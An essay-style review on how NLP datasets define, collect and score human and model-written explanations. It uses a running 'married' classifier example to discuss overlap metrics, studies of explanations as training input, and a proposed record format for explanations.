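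Gemini also looked specifically for *mathematical* definitions, so a paper that clearly defined its goal in words would have counted as having none. Yet Moshkovitz and colleagues accept that a problem statement need not be purely mathematical. The survey shows that formal definitions are uncommon, but not that 89% of researchers failed to say what they meant.

In their survey, Moshkovitz and colleagues, who include Rudin, use "explainability" for methods applied to a model after training, as opposed to interpretable models. According to Gemini's answers, though, about half of the papers were mainly about models designed to be interpretable, and only a quarter were mainly about explaining opaque models afterwards. Searching for both words was a sensible way to avoid missing relevant papers, but it also brought in many that don't fit the narrower definition of explainability.

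They also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners who had used such methods. Fifteen had difficulty understanding the results or explaining them to end users. Three of another nine respondents, who used only interpretable models, had the same difficulty. Nine people are too few for a comparison, but their answers fit Broniatowski's point that a model can be easy to inspect while its output remains hard to explain to the people who use it.

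### Are shared definitions necessary?

Most of the people Dhaini and colleagues interviewed wanted common definitions, partly to help newcomers. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider whether a consensus will emerge from practice, as theory has followed successful methods elsewhere in machine learning. They doubt it because researchers developing other models could see accuracy improve, while explanation research has no measure of progress as clear as that.

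That is a good argument for defining each goal precisely, but a weaker one for giving everyone the same vocabulary. One of the paper's examples of a well-defined goal is the counterfactual explanation, which identifies a minimal change to the input that would alter a prediction. Researchers can test whether a proposed change alters the prediction, and whether a smaller change would also alter it, without agreeing on what all explanations have in common. Moshkovitz and colleagues recommend that researchers specify what they are explaining and to whom, and researchers could do so under any of the definitions in the table.

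Doshi-Velez and Kim describe tests that would make a local definition more precise. In one, people see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In another, specialists use the system in their real work, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers measure whether the explanations help. The account of the score for "married" should help people predict the output, and the advice about bank rules should help compliance officers do their jobs. A paper that reported which test it used would be clear even if its authors called both things "interpretability".

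Local definitions work less well when people have to rely on each other's words, as in a contract or a regulation. Even then, describing what someone must provide can be more useful than using a general term. Broniatowski quotes a US credit rule that requires lenders to disclose the principal reasons for refusing an application and to "accurately describe the factors actually considered". Lenders must therefore give a faithful account of the decision, however "explainability" is defined. A bank buying the marriage classifier could likewise ask for the words that changed each output, the system's error rate and the action that staff should take.

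### What changes for annotators

The distinction between explanation and interpretation applies to systems. Annotators usually label texts without seeing any system, so they can't explain how a classifier will produce its output. Their account of whom "her" and "husband" describe shows why the label is correct but not what anyone should do about it, so it isn't an interpretation in Broniatowski's sense either.

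Broniatowski associates explanations with "how" questions and interpretations with "why" questions. Under this distinction, an annotator asked why the label is "married" could reasonably answer that a bank needs to find its clients' relatives. Asking "What in the sentence shows that these two people are married?" would rule out that answer.

Annotators need to know what the labels are for in order to choose them. Suppose a sentence mentions "Ana Ruiz and her former husband Tom Lee". If the bank wants only current spouses, the label is "not married", but if its rules also cover former spouses, it may want a label that includes them. The project's organizers should settle this in the label's definition before annotation starts, so that annotators don't each guess what the bank wants.

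Advice about what to do with a label should go in a separate field, preferably written by someone who knows the bank's rules. If a newspaper used the same labelled sentences to index its archive, the words "her husband" and the account of whom they describe would still support the label "married", but the instruction to check the rules on family members would not apply.

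## Treating every explanation as one type of label

A separate field for advice is little use if a scoring script later merges everything into one column called "explanation". Tan points out that leaderboards such as ERASER are built on the assumption that human explanations are valid and uniform. But explanations can all be valid without being uniform. They may answer different questions, or a dataset may contain only one of several good answers to the same question.

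ERASER is a mild case because it contains only highlights, so nobody can mistake a rule for an account of how a label follows. But annotators had different instructions for marking film reviews than for marking evidence for factual claims, so a model that agrees with them more on one of these datasets doesn't necessarily explain that task better.

The risk is greater with free text. In *When Can Models Learn From Explanations?*, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal use "explanation" for whatever people answer when asked why an example has its label. In one of their examples, from e-SNLI, the premise mentions a baby playing with a guitar, the hypothesis is "A blonde baby", and the explanation for "neutral" is "Not all babies are blonde." Another comes from TACRED, a set of sentences labelled with relations such as "spouse". Its explanation is that the phrase "'s husband" occurs between the two names,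 which are separated by at most five words.

The remark about babies gives a reason for one label, while the sentence about the phrase is a rule for finding couples. The rule fails as a mechanism because it leaves out what a husband is, and the remark fails as a procedure because no program could run it. An average quality score for the two datasets would therefore mean very little. Hase and Bansal avoid this problem by reporting each dataset's results separately.

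### How a false explanation can get full marks

Suppose a dataset gives the label "married" to "Ana Ruiz and her husband Tom Lee attended the opening". It includes one gold explanation, a human explanation treated as the correct answer: "Her refers to Ana Ruiz and husband describes Tom Lee." Three models also write explanations, and a script scores each by the words it shares with the gold explanation. The F1 score is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in the two texts. The last column applies the same formula to pairs of neighbouring words.

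| Model's explanation | Assessment | F1, single words | F1, word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| A husband is a married man, and Lee is hers. | A valid account in different words | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| The words her husband stand between Ana Ruiz and Tom Lee. | True, but gives only the position of the words | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| Her refers to Tom Lee and husband describes Ana Ruiz. | False | 1.00 | 0.67 |

The false explanation gets a perfect score on single words because it contains exactly the same words as the gold explanation. Scoring word pairs instead lowers all three scores but doesn't change their order. If the gold explanation had been "A husband is a married man, and Lee is hers," the correct account of "her" and "husband" and its false reversal would both have scored 0.30.

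Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend collecting several explanations per example, because scoring against only one can unfairly penalise a good alternative. In this case, a second gold explanation could raise the valid account's score to 1.00, but the false explanation would keep its perfect score, so someone still has to read the explanations. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, 12 people ranked 120 explanations of fact-checking decisions, three for each of 40 claims. They ranked the explanations separately for helpfulness, coverage, lack of redundancy, consistency and overall quality, so a complete but repetitive explanation could rank high for coverage and low for lack of redundancy.

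### When explanations make models more accurate

Another way to judge explanations is to test whether they improve a model's answers. Hase and Bansal began with an artificial task in which each example is a row of 20 whole numbers. The label depends on whether one number occurs more often than another, and a code at the start of the row determines which two numbers to compare. The explanation lists two candidate pairs, and the code selects one of them.

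A classifier trained on 5,000 rows with 500 different explanations was right 62.2% of the time without access to the explanations, and more than 98% of the time when it could look up explanations from the training rows. Training on ten times as many rows without explanations raised accuracy to only 87.11%. But when the data contained just a few different explanations, the classifier could learn what to count on its own and did equally well without them.

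The same method produced no significant improvement on real data, as these results for the full training sets show. The task in SemEval, as in TACRED, is to identify the relation between two things mentioned in a sentence.

| Dataset | Training examples | Explanations | Accuracy without explanations | Accuracy with explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e-SNLI | 549,367 | 549,367 | 91.06% | 91.41% |
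| SemEval | 7,016 | 203 | 76.94% | 76.91% |
| TACRED | 68,124 | 169 | 88.29% | 88.59% |

Hase and Bansal concluded that an explanation helps only if it provides information the model could not easily get from the input and if it is relevant to other examples. The system must also be able to find and interpret the explanation. They suspect that the real datasets fail at least one of these conditions but could not tell which.

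The likely obstacle differs between the datasets. The explanation "Not all babies are blonde" is relevant to very few other sentence pairs. The rule about "'s husband" applies to many sentences, but TACRED had only 169 such explanations. It also matters how researchers use a rule. Hancock's team got a large improvement from 30 similar rules by running them as programs. In the version of their paper published in *The First Workshop on Learning with Natural Language Supervision* (2022), Hase and Bansal knew of only three methods that had made language models more accurate with free-text explanations, all of which gave the explanations to the model as input.

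### Are human explanations always helpful?

Hase and Bansal never let a model see the explanation of the example it was labelling, because people's explanations often reveal the label. In *Are Human Explanations Always Helpful?*, Bingsheng Yao and colleagues did let models see it, and tested two older language models, T5 and BART, on five datasets. The table shows T5's accuracy. In ComVE, the task is to pick which of two sentences goes against common sense. ECQA is the successor to CoS-E.

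| Dataset | No explanations | Explanations only in the test | Explanations in training and test |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECQA | 57.2% | 74.6% | 98.9% |
| CoS-E v1.11 | 60.8% | 61.0% | 80.3% |
| CoS-E v1.0 | 69.5% | 64.5% | 87.8% |
| e-SNLI | 90.7% | 67.6% | 98.1% |
| ComVE | 88.0% | 52.7% | 94.9% |

Explanations helped on all five datasets when the model had trained with them. Without that training, they lowered T5's accuracy on three of the five datasets. On e-SNLI, accuracy fell most for neutral pairs, by more than 40%. Yao and colleagues suspect that negative wording, as in "not all babies are blonde", caused this drop, but did not test this.

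The same explanations helped T5 as input but lowered its accuracy when it had to write an explanation along with its answer. Accuracy fell from 69.5% to 64.6% on CoS-E v1.0 and from 57.2% to 51.3% on ECQA.

Yao and colleagues ranked the quality of the explanations by the sum of the gains in the last two columns. For both models, the order from best to worst was ECQA, CoS-E v1.11, CoS-E v1.0, e-SNLI and ComVE. But a model that already does well on a dataset has little room to improve. Explanations in training and testing removed about 80% of T5's errors on e-SNLI, compared with 50% on CoS-E v1.11, so by that measure e-SNLI's explanations helped more.

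A more serious problem is that an explanation consisting only of the correct label would score extremely well. ECQA's explanations discuss every answer choice, so T5 could probably work out the answer from the explanation without understanding the question. Hase and Bansal warn that tests like this can make the benefit of human labelling look like an improvement in the model. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that their score measures benefit to a model and may not match human judgements of quality. The score is useful to someone who will have human explanations for every new example, but few automatic systems will have them.

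### What people prefer

*Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations* (Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues, 2021) compares explanations by crowd workers with explanations by GPT-3, a language model from 2020, on 250 examples from each of three datasets. Three judges saw each example with its correct label and both explanations, then chose one explanation or called a tie. GPT-3 wrote one set of explanations after seeing 8 to 24 examples from the dataset, and a second set after seeing examples that the researchers had written themselves.

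| Dataset | GPT-3 preferred, dataset's examples | Crowd preferred | GPT-3 preferred, researchers' examples | Crowd preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8% | 20.3% | 78.9% | 7.2% |
| ECQA | 34.4% | 52.7% | 45.7% | 44.5% |
| e-SNLI | 24.8% | 63.6% | 40.7% | 49.6% |

Better examples clearly improved GPT-3's explanations. Given examples from CoS-E, it reproduced the sentence about rivers flowing "trough" valleys. So a model that scored well against CoS-E's gold explanations would have been good at imitating text that people liked less.

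But preference is not a reliable guide to content. Other judges rated the explanations on several properties, and acceptability barely correlated with whether an explanation added new information (0.05). It correlated more with grammar (0.31) and support for the label (0.22). GPT-3's explanations contained less new information than those in ECQA and e-SNLI. All three judges accepted only 46.3% of its explanations for common-sense questions and 31.5% for sentence pairs.

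The judges often thought that ECQA's explanations contained too much information. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that this is probably because ECQA's annotators had to explain why the other answers were wrong, which the judges were not assessing. The judges may therefore have marked explanations down for including what the annotators were asked to include.

The study had people judge explanations instead of writing them. GPT-3 wrote five explanations for each example, and all three judges accepted at least one for 79.5% of the common-sense questions and 51.2% of the sentence pairs. Judging takes less work than writing, and several people can judge the same text. But judges can only choose among the explanations they are given, and they need to know whether to look for a reason, a rule or something else.

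### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent studies often replace human explanations with ones written by language models. In *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?*, Dhaini, Vladika and colleagues (2025) had four models explain 840 e-SNLI pairs and 750 health claims. They then trained four smaller classifiers with and without the explanations, which were also available at test time.

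On e-SNLI, GPT-4o mini's explanations raised average accuracy by 17 to 19 percentage points, and human explanations raised it by about 29. For the health claims, the models' explanations helped more than the human ones. The e-SNLI comparison is uneven because the researchers told the models not to hint at the label, while the human writers had no such restriction and often revealed it. The extra benefit of the human explanations on e-SNLI may therefore come from the revealed label rather than from better reasoning.

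The explanations that helped the classifiers shared little wording with the human ones. On e-SNLI, their BLEU scores were at most 0.051 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers found that higher overlap tended to go with larger gains in accuracy. But when GPT-4o mini was given four human examples first, its BLEU score rose from 0.039 to 0.051 and the gain in accuracy fell from 19.4 to 17.1 points. That fall is small compared with the variation between classifiers, so we can conclude only that imitating people more closely brought no clear benefit.

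Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?*, put explanations into prompts instead. They gave four language models a few solved examples from each of six benchmarks, with explanations from people where available, from the model being tested, or from another model. On classification tasks, adding explanations often improved accuracy, and those from another model were competitive with human ones. The effects on mathematics problems varied more with the model and the source of the explanations. The models were also somewhat robust to explanations taken from other examples, so the benefit apparently did not depend entirely on a correct account of each answer.

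The explanandum changed during this experiment. The researchers chose examples that the model had answered incorrectly, then had it write what they call a self-explanation for the *correct* answer. On average, these texts helped more than the model's explanations of its own wrong answers, so they are useful in a prompt. But they explain why the correct answer is correct, not why the model got it wrong. The name "self-explanation" would mislead anyone who later used them to study the model's mistakes.

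Hase and Bansal predicted in 2021 that larger models would need fewer explanations because they would already contain more knowledge, but would also become better at using the explanations they received. Either effect could be larger, depending on the task. A current model doesn't need a definition of "husband", but it needs to be told whether a particular bank wants former spouses labelled as married.

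### Different reasons for the same label

Annotators who explain the same label can reason differently. *LiTEx* found this in e-SNLI and sorts the reasoning into eight categories. Six depend on the text: shared reference, sentence structure, word meaning, implied meaning, the absence of a mention, and logical conflict. Of the other two, one depends on everyday facts and the other on social norms and typical causes.

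Explanations fell into more than one category for 78% of entailment pairs, 57% of contradictions and 48% of neutral pairs. The more categories a pair had, the less similar its explanations were in wording and meaning. Scoring against a single gold explanation is therefore most likely to penalise a good answer where annotators had several ways of reaching the label.

Some of this variety comes from poor reasoning. In one pair, the premise describes a person standing outside, with a pile of coconuts on the ground, and the hypothesis is that the person is near the coconuts. One annotator explained that a person near a pile of coconuts "would be standing outside". The annotator reasoned backwards, from the hypothesis to part of the premise. *LiTEx* still puts the explanation under norms and typical causes, because its categories describe the type of reasoning and not its validity. Researchers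 therefore can't accept every different explanation as another correct answer.

The categories also helped models produce more varied explanations. GPT-4o wrote several explanations for each pair, and the researchers plotted them with the human ones on a map that places similar texts close together. GPT-4o's region of the map contained at least one human explanation for 21.6% of pairs. This rose to 56.1% when the prompt described the eight categories, but fell to 13.5% when the prompt was based on highlights. Part of the increase probably came from GPT-4o's explanations being more spread out, since the share of its region that overlapped with the human region stayed below 6%.

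*Agree, Disagree, Explain* (2025) applies the same categories to two more datasets in which annotators disagree about labels, to compare the reasoning of people who chose the same label and of those who chose different ones.

### The case for one broad category

There are good reasons to use "explanation" for all of these things. Wiegreffe and Marasović write that there is "no all-encompassing definition of explanation" and advise researchers to choose a suitable one for each task. If so, reserving the word for proximal mechanisms would be a choice of vocabulary rather than a discovery. The lack of a single definition favours a broad category in surveys and catalogues, where readers would rather see a few irrelevant datasets than miss a useful one. It does not justify scoring a rule against an account of "her" and "husband", because without a shared definition there is no reason to expect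 all explanations to look alike.

A broad category can also be practical in training. A developer who only wants a more accurate classifier can combine accounts, rules and highlights, and keep the mixture if accuracy improves on new examples. Hase and Bansal use simple statistical models to show that the same information can sometimes yield equally good predictions as an input to the model or as a constraint on it, so an explanation's type doesn't dictate how a developer has to use it.

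Some evidence suggests that training on one style of explanation can help with others. *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models* (2025) used an attribution method to construct one-word explanations that were approximately faithful to a model's answers. Training on them generally made the model's explanations more faithful, including those in other styles. But all the explanations were of the model's own output, and most of the tests involved single words. The result supports mixing styles when they all explain the same thing, but it doesn't show that training on an annotator's reasons for a label would teach a model to report its own reasons.

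Few researchers have compared mixtures of explanation types with separate types. *A survey on improving NLP models with human explanations* (Hartmann and Sonntag, 2022) found almost no studies that compared different types of explanation or different ways of training on them. In one exception, highlights and free text from e-SNLI gave similar results, perhaps because the instructions encouraged workers to reuse their highlighted words in the free text. Hartmann and Sonntag suggest Tan's three categories as a starting point for matching explanations to tasks.

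Another argument for broad categories is that fine ones are harder and more expensive to annotate. *LiTEx* puts "A man cannot be both tall and short at the same time" under logical conflict, but "Tall and short are not the same" under word meaning. Many annotators would miss the difference. Two people still reached a kappa of 0.862 on 201 explanations, so people can apply even fine categories consistently. The programs tested did worse, with the best putting 70.2% of explanations in the right category and GPT-4o 58.3%.

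For a large dataset, it may be wise to use only a few types of explanation and allow "mixed" for items such as a worked mathematics solution that contains both steps and reasons. Even when individual explanations are hard to sort, the dataset's makers should still include the question that annotators answered, because they already know it and can usually record it once for the whole collection.

### A record for the Ruiz and Lee sentence

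Here is how a dataset could store three explanations for the label "married" in the sentence "Ana Ruiz and her husband Tom Lee attended the opening". All the details are invented.

| Field | Account | Rule | Report on a classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | "Her" refers to Ana Ruiz, and "husband" describes Tom Lee. | If "and her husband" is all that stands between two names, choose "married". | Removing "her husband" changes the output to "not married". |
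| Explanandum | Why the label is correct | How to reach the label, here and elsewhere | Why this classifier produced the label |
| Kind of content | Proximal mechanism | Procedure | Result of a test on a model |
| Verbatim question | "How do the words in this sentence show that these two people are married?" | "What rule would help someone find other married couples?" | "Which phrase, if removed, changes the output?" |
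| Author | An annotator who chose "married" before seeing the dataset's label | The same annotator | A program that removed one phrase at a time |
| Constraints | No more than two sentences; must mention both people | Must refer only to words and their positions | Phrases of up to three words |
| Suitable uses | Teaching a reader; judging other accounts, with a person checking valid alternatives | Labelling new sentences after a test of accuracy | Debugging this version of the classifier |

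These fields let a scoring script compare each account only with others that answer the same question. The script can also test the rule on new sentences, such as the ambiguous one about Mary Cole and her sister. If the developers retrain the classifier, they will have to repeat the test that removes "her husband", but the account of whom the words describe will still be correct.

Much of this record follows the advice of Wiegreffe and Marasović. They want dataset makers to publish the exact instructions and list every constraint in a datasheet, a document that describes how a dataset was made. For each constraint, the makers should state whether a valid explanation has to satisfy it and how it might affect training and evaluation. The two-sentence limit, for instance, only keeps the accounts short, so a good three-sentence account should not lose marks. They also recommend checking whether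 people agree with a label before they explain it, which is why the author field mentions the annotator's own choice.

The fields for the explanandum and the kind of content go beyond the datasheet of Wiegreffe and Marasović, who treat every dataset as an answer to the same question and so have less need for them. Most of the other fields would have the same value throughout a dataset, so adding them would take almost no work. Recording the kind of content takes more work if annotators wrote in an empty text box, because one may have given a reason and another a rule.

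The author field has also become harder to fill in. *Multimodal UNcommonsense* (2026) collected explanations from people that connect pictures with unusual outcomes, then used GPT-4o to revise them so that the connections were clearer and more specific. This reverses an approach that Wiegreffe and Marasović recommend, in which people edit explanations drafted by other people or programs.

The human explanations averaged 2.29 on a specificity scale from 1 to 5, compared with 3.46 for explanations written entirely by language models and 3.63 for the revised versions. About 71% of the human explanations were in the lowest two levels, but only 11% of the revised ones were. The dataset reports the three groups separately, so readers can see how much the revision changed. Labeling the revised texts simply as "human" would hide this. Someone training a model to write specific explanations might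 well choose the revised texts, while someone studying what people leave unsaid would need the originals.
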